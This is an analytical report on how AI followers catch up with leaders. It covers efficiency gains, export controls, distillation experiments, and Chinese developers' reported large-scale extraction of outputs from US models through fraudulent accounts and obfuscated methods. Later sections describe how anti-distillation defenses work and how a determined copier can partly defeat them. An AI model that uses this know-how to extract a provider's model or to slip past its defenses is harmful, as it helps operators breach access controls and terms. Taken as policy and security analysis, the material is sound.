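A leader that sells a product reveals that the product can be built, even if it keeps its methods secret, and knowing this can help competitors as much as any document. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once one runner had done it, others tried harder because they knew it was possible. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. OpenAI's o1 showed every other AI company that training a model to reason at length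 was worth the effort.

Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still have to train a model, and Epoch AI uses three months as a typical time for that. The follower would remain about three months behind unless it was already working on the same idea or could adapt a model it had. In practice, it also has to find out what works. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to do most of the research despite copying.

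R1 may have appeared at an unusually good time for a follower. Training models to reason was a new technique that brought large gains for relatively little compute, and every developer was still learning to use it. A follower would find it harder to match an advance that depended on a much larger training run.

### How better methods lower a follower's costs

Algorithmic efficiency measures how much compute is needed to reach a fixed score. If better methods cut that amount by a factor of g every year, a follower that arrives t years after the leader needs 1/gᵗ of the leader's compute to match its score.

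Earlier research put the factor at roughly 3 a year. Ho and his co-authors obtained higher but broadly consistent estimates. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, has suggested that the cost of catching up to a level someone else has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year.

The difference is very large for a follower. If the leader's training run cost 100 million dollars, and the price of compute did not change, a follower would pay:

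| Delay behind the leader | Efficiency improves 3 times a year | 16 times a year | 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $69 million | $40 million | $26 million |
| 8 months | $48 million | $16 million | $7 million |
| 12 months | $33 million | $6 million | $2 million |

For example, if the factor is 16 and the delay is 8 months (two-thirds of a year), the follower needs 1/16^(2/3), or about 1/6.3, of the leader's compute, so it pays about $16 million.

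The same formula gives the time a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would need to match the leader's model. The wait would be about 25 months if progress is 3 times a year, 10 months at 16 times, and about 7 months at 60 times. Chinese developers have roughly this disadvantage and are usually four to eight months behind, so ordinary progress at 3 times a year cannot explain how they keep up, though MIRI's range comes closer.

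But that does not prove that methods improve 16- to 60-fold a year. Some followers use their compute more efficiently than the leader does on the same date, concentrate on the abilities that popular tests measure, or train on the leader's outputs, as US companies accuse DeepSeek and others of doing. All of these can reduce the compute needed to catch up without any general advance in methods. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 had about the same ECI score as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three months earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about an eighth of the compute. An eightfold gain every three months would amount to several thousandfold in a year, which is implausible. Most of the difference in compute must therefore come from how the two companies built their models, and an estimate that relies on a few very efficient followers could be too high for the same reason.

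An AI leader can stay far ahead even when catching up is cheap, because it can use the better methods too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of improved efficiency. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance. The performance effect lets every developer, including the one with the most compute, reach a higher level than before.

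Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 10, and a dangerous capability needs 200 units with today's methods. The leader can develop it once methods are twice as efficient, while the follower has to wait until they are 20 times as efficient. The follower then has the system it feared, but the leader's 100 units can now do what would once have taken 2,000. The leader still has ten times the follower's effective compute, so it may have found capabilities that the follower cannot yet reach.

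This weakens the argument that a laggard has no motive to attack if it can catch up cheaply. A laggard that worries about one specific system, such as a program that could disable its air defenses, will be reassured when it can build its own. But if it worries about the balance of power, its concern is what the leader's newest system can do to it, and better methods may not reduce that threat. More efficient methods narrow the gap only if they help the laggard more than the leader. Epoch AI doubts that copied methods alone could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute, because ideas flow in both directions. It thinks training on the leader's outputs helps laggards more than leaders, but probably not enough to close the gap.

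### What export controls have changed

Since 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China. The Chinese company DeepSeek still built V3, a model close to the frontier, using the H800, a weaker version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. The chip shortage may have encouraged some of DeepSeek's inventions, since a developer with few chips has more reason to take risks on methods that save compute.

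The restrictions have had more effect on quantity. According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Its estimate for GPT-5, released five months earlier, is 11 times higher but speculative. The two models had nearly the same ECI score. Chinese developers have kept up in quality while training on much less compute, but the shortage limits how many model copies and experiments they can run.

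Many Chinese companies have also depended on renting computing power in foreign data centers, which gave them access to Nvidia chips without importing any. A US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 requires licenses for much of this business. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the companies who expect serious delays. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the launch may slip into 2027. In the meantime, it released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major models and expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

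The effect of the chip rules is hard to separate from that of other obstacles. The same sources say that American companies' defenses against distillation had slowed Z.ai before the new rule took effect. Chinese companies are also adapting. Moonshot is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers, and DeepSeek is moving to Huawei chips.

In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of the export controls and the difficulty of expanding Chinese chip production quickly. It was less sure about the longer term. China could eventually make enough of its own chips, but by then American companies might be using their larger supply to run many more AI systems as researchers. The capability gap could then widen even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

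## Experiments on how much capability distillation transfers

Distillation, unlike better training methods, mainly helps the laggard, because a weaker model has more to learn from a stronger one. Researchers can measure the benefit by comparing a model's scores before and after it trains on a teacher's outputs. Most of these experiments use models much smaller than the ones governments worry about, so the results may not apply directly to a gap between countries.

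### How distillation works

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tried to produce a reasoning model with as little training as possible. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose the prompts, collecting 59,029 questions from 16 sources. More than half were mathematics problems from a single collection.
2. They sent each question to the teacher, Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, and saved its reasoning and its answer.
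3. They filtered the results. They dropped badly formatted examples and most questions that either of two weaker models could already solve, then selected 1,000 questions from 50 subject areas, favoring those with long reasoning.
4. They trained the student, an open-weight Qwen model with 32 billion weights. This took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips.
5. They tested the student on questions that it had not seen in training.

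The student's score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 26.7 to 50.0 percent, and to 56.7 percent when the researchers also made it continue reasoning each time it was about to stop. The teacher scored 60.0 percent, which is one more correct answer on the 30-problem test.

The training run used about 7 chip-hours, which would cost about 14 dollars at the rental price DeepSeek assumed for its own chips. That excludes the far larger cost of originally training the Qwen model.

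Filtering the examples mattered more than their quantity. Training on all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the filtered set, while choosing 1,000 at random, or only by length or variety, lowered the AIME score by around 30 percent on average. Only 53.6 percent of the teacher's answers in the filtered set were correct, so the student was probably learning how to work through a long problem, using mathematics it already knew.

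### Probabilities, text and reasoning

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Suppose the teacher gives "therefore" 60 percent and "so" 30 percent, and then writes "therefore". A student that trains on the text sees only the word the teacher chose. A student that trains on the probabilities also learns that "so" would have been a reasonable choice. It does this by reducing the difference between the two models' predictions, which researchers often measure as:

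**Σ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)]**

Here q(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out that "distillation" originally meant this kind of matching, rather than training on text alone.

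Companies that sell access to a model usually provide only text. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explains that a customer can send any prompt but cannot see the model's output probabilities, training data or design. The probabilities would be useful to a competitor, though most customers don't need them. However, they are harder to use than text across model families, because developers divide words into tokens differently. *From Solver Trajectories to Teaching Trajectories* (2026) notes that methods based on probabilities generally assume a shared vocabulary.

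How much capability transfers also depends on whether the student model can see the teacher's reasoning. The answer to a mathematics problem may be a single number, while the reasoning can run to thousands of words that the student can imitate. According to *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have hidden the full reasoning from customers or replaced it with a summary.

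Even complete text is imperfect training material, because a student that imitates it practices continuing the teacher's sentences, but in use has to continue its own, including its mistakes. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that these errors build up over long tasks. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. If the student gave a token a probability of 10 percent and the teacher would have given it 50 percent, training makes the student more likely to write that token next time. This normally requires the teacher's probabilities, so a laggard can do it with an open-weight teacher or a model of its own, but not with a model that returns only text.

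### Imitating ChatGPT in 2023

When ChatGPT appeared, several groups trained small open models on its answers and claimed to have nearly matched it. Gudibande and colleagues tested the claim by training models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But the models scored no better than before the imitation training, and sometimes worse, on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general academic subjects. When asked to compare two machine-learning methods, one model produced a list laid out like ChatGPT's, but its explanation was completely wrong.

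Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked much better than imitating it broadly. After training on about 6,000 synthetic examples modeled on one factual test, the student models quickly approached ChatGPT's score on that test. Scores for broad ability rose steadily with a larger base model but not with more imitation data.

The student models were tiny by current standards and were trained mostly on ordinary conversations. The negative result doesn't apply to reasoning, where later students improved a great deal.

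### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek provided the clearest comparison when it released R1. It trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on about 800,000 samples generated with R1, without any reinforcement learning. It also trained a Qwen base model of the same size by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, without a teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* gives these scores, in percent:

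| Test | Reinforcement learning only | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 (broader mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

Distillation gave better results on every test. Muennighoff and colleagues list the ordinary version of the Qwen model at 26.7 percent on AIME and 49.0 percent on GPQA Diamond. From those starting scores, distillation closed about 86 percent of the gap to R1 on AIME, which tests competition mathematics, but only 58 percent on GPQA Diamond, which tests science. These shares are rough because DeepSeek may have started from a slightly different version of the model.

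The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, the teacher model. This is reasonable when estimating a laggard's costs, since the leader pays for the teacher. But DeepSeek owned R1 and had access to all of its reasoning, while a company copying a rival's commercial model would usually have less access.

### Distilling the skills of software agents

Models increasingly work as agents, which carry out long tasks by reading files, running programs and correcting their own errors. An early mistake affects the later steps, so agent skills may be harder to copy than mathematical skills.

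*SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested distillation with a 9-billion-weight Qwen student and a 27-billion-weight teacher. The student tried to fix faults in real software, and the teacher scored what the student wrote. After training on 5,000 tasks, the student improved from 57.9 to as much as 61.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified, and from 35.9 to as much as 39.4 percent on the harder SWE-bench Pro. Another group's reinforcement learning method had brought the same student to 59.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified.

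Imitating the teacher's own attempts instead lowered the student's score by 3.1 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.4 on SWE-bench Pro. He and colleagues had kept the teacher's failed attempts in the data, and they expect that training only on successful ones would recover part of the loss. Still, imitating attempts is closer to what a laggard can do with a closed model than the method that worked, which needed the teacher's probabilities.

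In a separate test, they distilled a larger student, GLM-4.5-Air, from DeepSeek's V4 Flash, although the two models divide text into tokens differently. The student gained about 4 points on SWE-bench Pro and 4.4 on a multilingual version. Gains of this size are much smaller than the 46 points that R1's student gained in competition mathematics, perhaps partly because these students were already competent agents.

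With enough good training data, imitation can also produce capable agents. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) collected more than 200,000 records of agents doing tasks, using MiniMax-M2.5 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model as teachers. Agents trained on these records reached 61.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 36.8 percent on SWE-bench Pro. According to the paper, they probably inherit their teachers' biases and systematic errors.

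Small differences in format can ruin distillation. In *Hybrid-Gym* (2026), a student model improved when trained on successful work by Anthropic's Claude but got worse when trained on successful work by OpenAI's o3-mini on the same kind of task. o3-mini often put its reasoning and its actions in separate messages, and the student learned to reason without ever acting. With the messages joined, the same data improved the student.

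Developers use distillation in very large models. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) cites Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion weights and was trained partly by on-policy distillation from several teachers. But companies mainly use this method to merge their own specialist models into one of the same size, according to He and colleagues. This use shows that a large model can absorb skills from a teacher, but not how much it would gain from training on text from a rival's model.

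### How much depends on the student

The same 800,000 samples from R1 produced very different results in different student models. On AIME, Qwen students with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 28.9, 55.5, 69.7 and 72.6 percent respectively. A Llama student with 70 billion weights scored 70.0 percent, less than the 32-billion-weight Qwen student, so size was not the only factor. A laggard therefore needs a strong base model to make good use of the leader's answers. Similarly, the East German industries that gained most from stolen research were those already close to the West German level.

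A stronger teacher does not always produce a better student. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 235 and 671 billion weights often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) calls this a capacity gap, in which the teacher becomes harder to imitate as it improves, and the student can eventually get worse. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that the effect varies between tasks, and that most students still did better than before distillation.

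The way a teacher reasons also affects the student's accuracy. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of them trained to reason more briefly. The student reached 56.88 percent accuracy with the briefer teacher and 58.96 percent with the other, perhaps because the briefer teacher skipped steps that a weaker model needed.

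If a weaker teacher often works as well as a stronger one, as these findings suggest, a leader may not deprive a laggard of much by keeping its best model off the market. In *How distillation is used today*, Nathan Lambert writes that projects building open training data have struggled to get better results from the strongest teachers, and that open-weight models may be easier to learn from.

### Performance outside the trained tasks

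A country's AI capability covers many fields, so a student model's best score overstates how much of the gap it has closed if it got worse in other fields. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) measured this trade-off with a 1.7-billion-weight student and larger teachers. Imitating the teachers' text recovered 99.3 percent of their advantage on the trained agent tasks but lowered the student's scores elsewhere by 14.8 points. On-policy distillation recovered only 73.3 percent but lowered scores elsewhere by 3.3 points.

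*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) found a similar pattern in a 14-billion-weight model. Training the model to imitate mathematical reasoning left its scores on non-reasoning tasks flat or lower, while reinforcement learning on the same problems improved most of them. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also found poor transfer after short training, but stronger transfer after longer training. It concluded that transfer depends jointly on training length, data and the base model.

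Distilled models can also take more compute to run. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) found that student models copied the length of their teachers' reasoning without learning when a long explanation was useful. They needed about 2.4 times as many tokens per correct answer as before distillation. A laggard short of chips would get correspondingly fewer correct answers from the same hardware.

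### Whether a student can pass its teacher

Researchers usually assume that a student model can't outperform its teacher, as *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) reports an exception, in which a student outperformed each of the specialist models that taught it. Those specialists were copies of one small model, each trained with reinforcement learning in a different field. The developers had to create the specialists' skills first, so this is a better way to combine capabilities a developer already has rather than a way to overtake a rival by copying its model.

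A laggard could also distill first and then continue with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models in its experiment, but expected that doing so would improve them substantially. It also wrote that going beyond human intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Both take compute, so a laggard that uses distillation to get around a compute shortage will face that shortage again once it has to make progress of its own.

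### Measured effects of defenses

A leader that wants to keep selling its model has to make the outputs less useful to a competitor without making them worse for customers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) defines success as a large drop in the student's accuracy with almost no drop in the teacher's.

Hiding a model's reasoning gives only partial protection against distillation. Allouah and colleagues trained student models on the reasoning summaries that commercial models display and found that the students still improved meaningfully.

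Other defenses alter the teacher's reasoning itself, using words that still look plausible but are less useful for training. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) reworded the reasoning while keeping its information, and lowered the scores of students with up to 32 billion weights. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Hartman, Choraria and Jayaraman (2026) consistently hindered students of about 1 to 3 billion weights while preserving the teacher's performance.

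Such results may overstate how well the defenses work. When Allouah and colleagues tested leading defenses against a student that made better use of the same outputs, its accuracy on mathematics problems was roughly 50 percent higher than in the usual test. At that rate, a defense that seemed to hold a student to 20 percent accuracy would have held it to about 30 percent. The researchers regard this as a lower bound on what a determined copier could learn.

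Defenses against distillation can make a model worse for customers. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that a protected model can reach the right answer through reasoning that is of little use to a reader. The defenses also slow the teacher model. Allouah and colleagues measured a time overhead of about 2.9 times for the best earlier method and 1.6 times for their own faster one.

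Most of this research is about protecting written reasoning, which the leading American companies already hide at least in part. An agent's work is harder to hide, because a customer who pays to have software fixed has to receive the fixed code.

### From small students to a national gap

Experiments on small students could overstate or understate how much capability distillation transfers. Small students start far below their teachers, so they have more to gain than a Chinese model already within months of the frontier. But larger students made better use of R1's samples, so a frontier-sized one might learn things a small one cannot.

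People who follow the training of large models disagree about how much distillation contributes. The technology writer Ben Thompson argued that developers were using it during reinforcement learning and that it was becoming more important. Lambert replied that the strongest models are too expensive to use this way and would not add much. He thinks distillation matters mainly at an earlier stage, when a developer trains on up to about a million prompts with good answers, and that its share of a model's final performance is falling as reinforcement learning grows. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also considers it a useful start but not the main driver of Chinese progress, and doubts that losing access would slow Chinese companies much. No controlled experiment on a frontier-sized student has tested these opinions.

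A simple calculation shows what would have to be true for distillation to shorten a national lag. Suppose the laggard's own model is L months behind when the leader releases a new one, distillation closes a fraction f of the gap, and collecting the answers and training take t months. The student's lag on release is then:

**L(1 − f) + t**

If L is 8 months and t is 2 months, closing 86 percent of the gap, as R1's student did in competition mathematics, would cut the lag to about 3 months. Closing 58 percent, as it did in science, would cut the lag to about 5 months. If distillation closed only a quarter of the gap, the lag would still be 8 months, and the laggard would be no better off than if it had kept pace through its own work. These figures are only a rough guide, because closing a given share of the gap in test scores does not necessarily close the same share of the gap in months.

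The lag also cannot fall below t unless the student surpasses its teacher, and any time the leader spends using the model privately before release adds to the lag. Distillation would help a laggard most when the leader had opened a wide gap in a new field and then sold access to the model. Lambert gives the example of a test of research-level physics on which American companies are far ahead. A first set of answers from a frontier model could give a follower a starting point.

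## Reported distillation campaigns against US models

American companies say that Chinese developers have been collecting very large numbers of answers from their models without permission. Large developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, so the dispute is about authorization. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, distinguishes authorized distillation from the "adversarial" kind. OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its outputs to develop competing models. Anthropic has similar terms and does not sell access to its Claude models in China.

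### The accusations

The accusations began soon after DeepSeek released R1. Asia Financial's *Curbing Chinese Access to US AI Models May be Hard* reports that in January 2025 OpenAI said it knew of groups in China trying to replicate American models through distillation and was reviewing whether DeepSeek had done so. But Naveen Rao, a vice president at the American software company Databricks, called learning from rivals "par for the course" and compared it to carmakers examining one another's engines.

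On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent the House Select Committee on China a memo accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work. OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of getting past its defenses, as Bloomberg reported in the Taipei Times (2026). Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI blamed DeepSeek employees and that Google reported similar attempts against its Gemini models the same month.

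Anthropic followed on February 23 with *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and a reply, through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said it had identified the companies from technical records, such as request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If other followers react as quickly, almost all of the delay in distilling a new model comes from collecting its answers and training on them.

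Later counts were much higher. In a letter dated June 10, Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the new figures: over 151 million exchanges for Alibaba and 23 million for Moonshot from May to July, over 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days of July, and over 3.4 million for Z.ai in June and July. The two Alibaba counts cover overlapping periods, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

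The accusation with the most official backing comes from a September advisory, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data.

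The agencies listed the models that each company had supposedly copied. The list for DeepSeek includes Claude 3.7 and GPT-5 among the models used to train V3 and R1, but DeepSeek had released both V3 and R1 by January 2025, before either American model was available. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to download, so Moonshot could have used that model without accessing OpenAI's servers.

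In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, published a report on the campaigns. Its online companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges by four companies. The total combines Anthropic's figures from February and June, which SCSP warns nobody has independently verified. Toner (2026) also relied on Anthropic's counts when testifying to the Senate in April, and called Anthropic's report the most detailed of those from the three leading American companies.

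### Evidence from China and the Chinese replies

Chinese documents provide evidence that does not depend on the accusers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and The Straits Times published the results in November 2026 as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. In a 2024 paper, for example, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, turning them into 10,750 bilingual examples and using those to train Alibaba's 72-billion-weight Qwen model. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material for smaller Qwen models.

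These papers leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, and the researchers did not hide it. The papers are much weaker evidence of secret campaigns on the scale Anthropic describes, since the Shanghai project used thousands of answers rather than millions.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to companies short of computing power because they can pay for one difficult answer and train on it repeatedly. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to spread cheap AI through manufacturing, and eight agencies included it in a policy package in January 2026. But The Straits Times reports that official documents do not instruct companies to distill American models. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work, much as stolen technology seems to have displaced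 research in East Germany.

American officials raised the issue with Chinese regulators at talks in Chengdu in July. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but it made no firm commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator to distinguish ordinary use of a foreign model from organized collection, which suggests some expect tighter rules.

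Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's improvements and credits changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). The American agencies claim that Moonshot trained K3 on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Both accounts could be partly true, because a developer can improve a model's design and its training data at the same time.

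Developers also use Chinese models as teachers. The agent records in *Open-SWE-Traces*, described earlier, came from MiniMax and Alibaba models. But those companies had published the weights, so nobody needed a disguised account to use the models.

### How the volumes compare with published experiments

The reported volumes are large compared with those in published research. Muennighoff and colleagues trained on 1,000 examples, the Shanghai researchers on 10,750, and DeepSeek on about 800,000 when it distilled R1 into smaller models. The table below compares Anthropic's counts with DeepSeek's 800,000, assuming each exchange becomes one training example. The last column instead assumes 50 exchanges per task, because a single agent task can take dozens of exchanges.

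| Company and period | Exchanges attributed by Anthropic | Multiple of the 800,000 samples from R1 | Agent tasks, at 50 exchanges each |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, reported in February 2026 | 150,000 | 0.2 | 3,000 |
| DeepSeek, 14 days of July 2026 | 12.1 million | 15 | 242,000 |
| Moonshot, reported in February 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 | 68,000 |
| Moonshot, May to July 2026 | 23 million | 29 | 460,000 |
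| MiniMax, reported in February 2026 | 13 million | 16 | 260,000 |
| Z.ai, June and July 2026 | 3.4 million | 4 | 68,000 |
| Alibaba, May to July 2026 | 151 million | 189 | 3 million |

*Open-SWE-Traces* contains just over 200,000 agent records, enough to train fairly capable programming agents. On these assumptions, four of the seven campaigns collected more records than that.

Developers discard much of the data they collect. Muennighoff and colleagues kept about one example in 59, and training on the 1,000 they kept brought large gains in competition mathematics. Keeping the same share of the 150,000 exchanges first attributed to DeepSeek would leave about 2,500 examples, more than twice as many. Even this campaign, the smallest, could therefore have taught a model something useful in a narrow field.

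The companies also used some exchanges for purposes other than collecting examples to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade other answers in some exchanges, which produces a score rather than text to copy. Infobae reports that Alibaba also used Claude to build its training infrastructure, and the agencies say that MiniMax used it for ordinary programming. Moonshot allegedly passed nearly 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as its own. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* reports that Moonshot also trained on those exchanges.

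The comparison is also weak evidence about the largest models, since the student models in these experiments were much smaller than V3. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens, less than 0.2 percent of the text DeepSeek used to train V3. That much data could improve particular skills, but a model would have to get most of its general knowledge elsewhere.

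### How much of China's progress distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert and Beren, cited above, are closer to the second view.

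Anthropic has several reasons to stress the danger. It competes with the companies it accuses and has consistently supported export controls on chips. In February it argued that Chinese advances depend "in significant part" on extracted capabilities, so they do not prove that the controls have failed. *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (Osmonbekov, 2026) connected the complaint about Alibaba to Anthropic's share offering, before which investors must judge how well a leading AI company can defend its position against China. Anthropic's counts could still be right despite these interests, since it can see its own traffic. But it cannot tell from its records how good the Chinese models would have been without the extracted capabilities, and Chinese developers have reasons to credit their own engineers.

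The reported distillation campaigns do not easily explain how Chinese models narrowed the gap with US models, because much of the narrowing probably came first. SCSP estimates that the best Chinese model was roughly 26 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2023 and only 3 points behind in January 2025. The American agencies date the campaigns from at least late 2024, and while they were under way the gap grew again, to about 9 points by November 2025. Undetected distillation could have contributed to the earlier gains, and the gap might have grown faster without the later campaigns. SCSP cautions that Chinese engineering cannot be separated from copying using benchmark scores.

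A developer that lost access to its teacher model would be a better test, and the delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 may be the nearest example. The anonymous source who described the delay to The Business Times blamed safeguards against distillation for only part of it, and did not say how much. In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights and which the company says matches models three or four times its size. If the source is right, losing access slowed Z.ai but did not stop it from releasing a new model.

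Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA that defenses against distillation would mostly affect post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks, and would therefore mostly affect updates between major releases. He expects limits on computing power to do more damage to the large training runs behind new flagship models. This is consistent with evidence that distilled answers could provide only a small share of training data, and it implies that the United States would slow a trailing competitor more by restricting chips than by closing accounts used for distillation.

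### The American response

Anthropic tightened its identity checks, built systems to detect suspicious patterns of use, and shared technical evidence with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. These defenses seem to have had some effect. Infobae reports that Z.ai first tried to extract the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, but found it better protected and turned to the weaker Opus 4.6. A leader may therefore be able to protect its most sensitive capabilities while still selling access to its models.

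NSA, CISA and FBI also recommended that companies subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. Experiments on such defenses suggest that a determined copier would still learn a good deal. Legitimate customers mistaken for distillers would also get worse answers.

Legal penalties have been slower to arrive, partly because distillation is not illegal in itself. On July 23 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. Foreign organizations on the Entity List generally need a license to buy controlled American products. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that by mid-October the government had not listed any company for distillation. In November it added the data center company Megaspeed and six affiliates for suspected diversion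 of AI chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

The Commerce Department went further on chips, announcing on November 16 the rule on foreign data centers mentioned earlier, which took effect three days later. The Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) explains that exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that gives Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips with about the same score to train V3.

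The rule also requires licenses for most shipments of such chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, but exempts companies based in the United States. Some data centers that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the Chinese industry, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba have the most to lose because they depend more on foreign data centers than other Chinese developers do.

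The rule took effect on the second day of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, where Presidents Trump and Xi met and agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in China's summary of the meeting, and its account of the summit includes no agreement on distillation. In September, Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other about AI incidents. Guo Shan, an economist quoted by CNA, thought a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China had probably reduced the chance of AI safety talks since then.

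### Copying as a matter for trade and law enforcement

So far, the US government has responded to copying with public accusations, diplomatic complaints, threats of sanctions and export licenses. American companies have closed accounts. In the bargaining models, a leader attacks only if it expects to lose a great deal of power from the copying. Losing some sales and a few months of its lead is a much smaller harm, and American companies have stayed ahead throughout. The response therefore shows how a leader treats copying that leaves it ahead. A leader might react differently if a rival were about to match a system it considered decisive.

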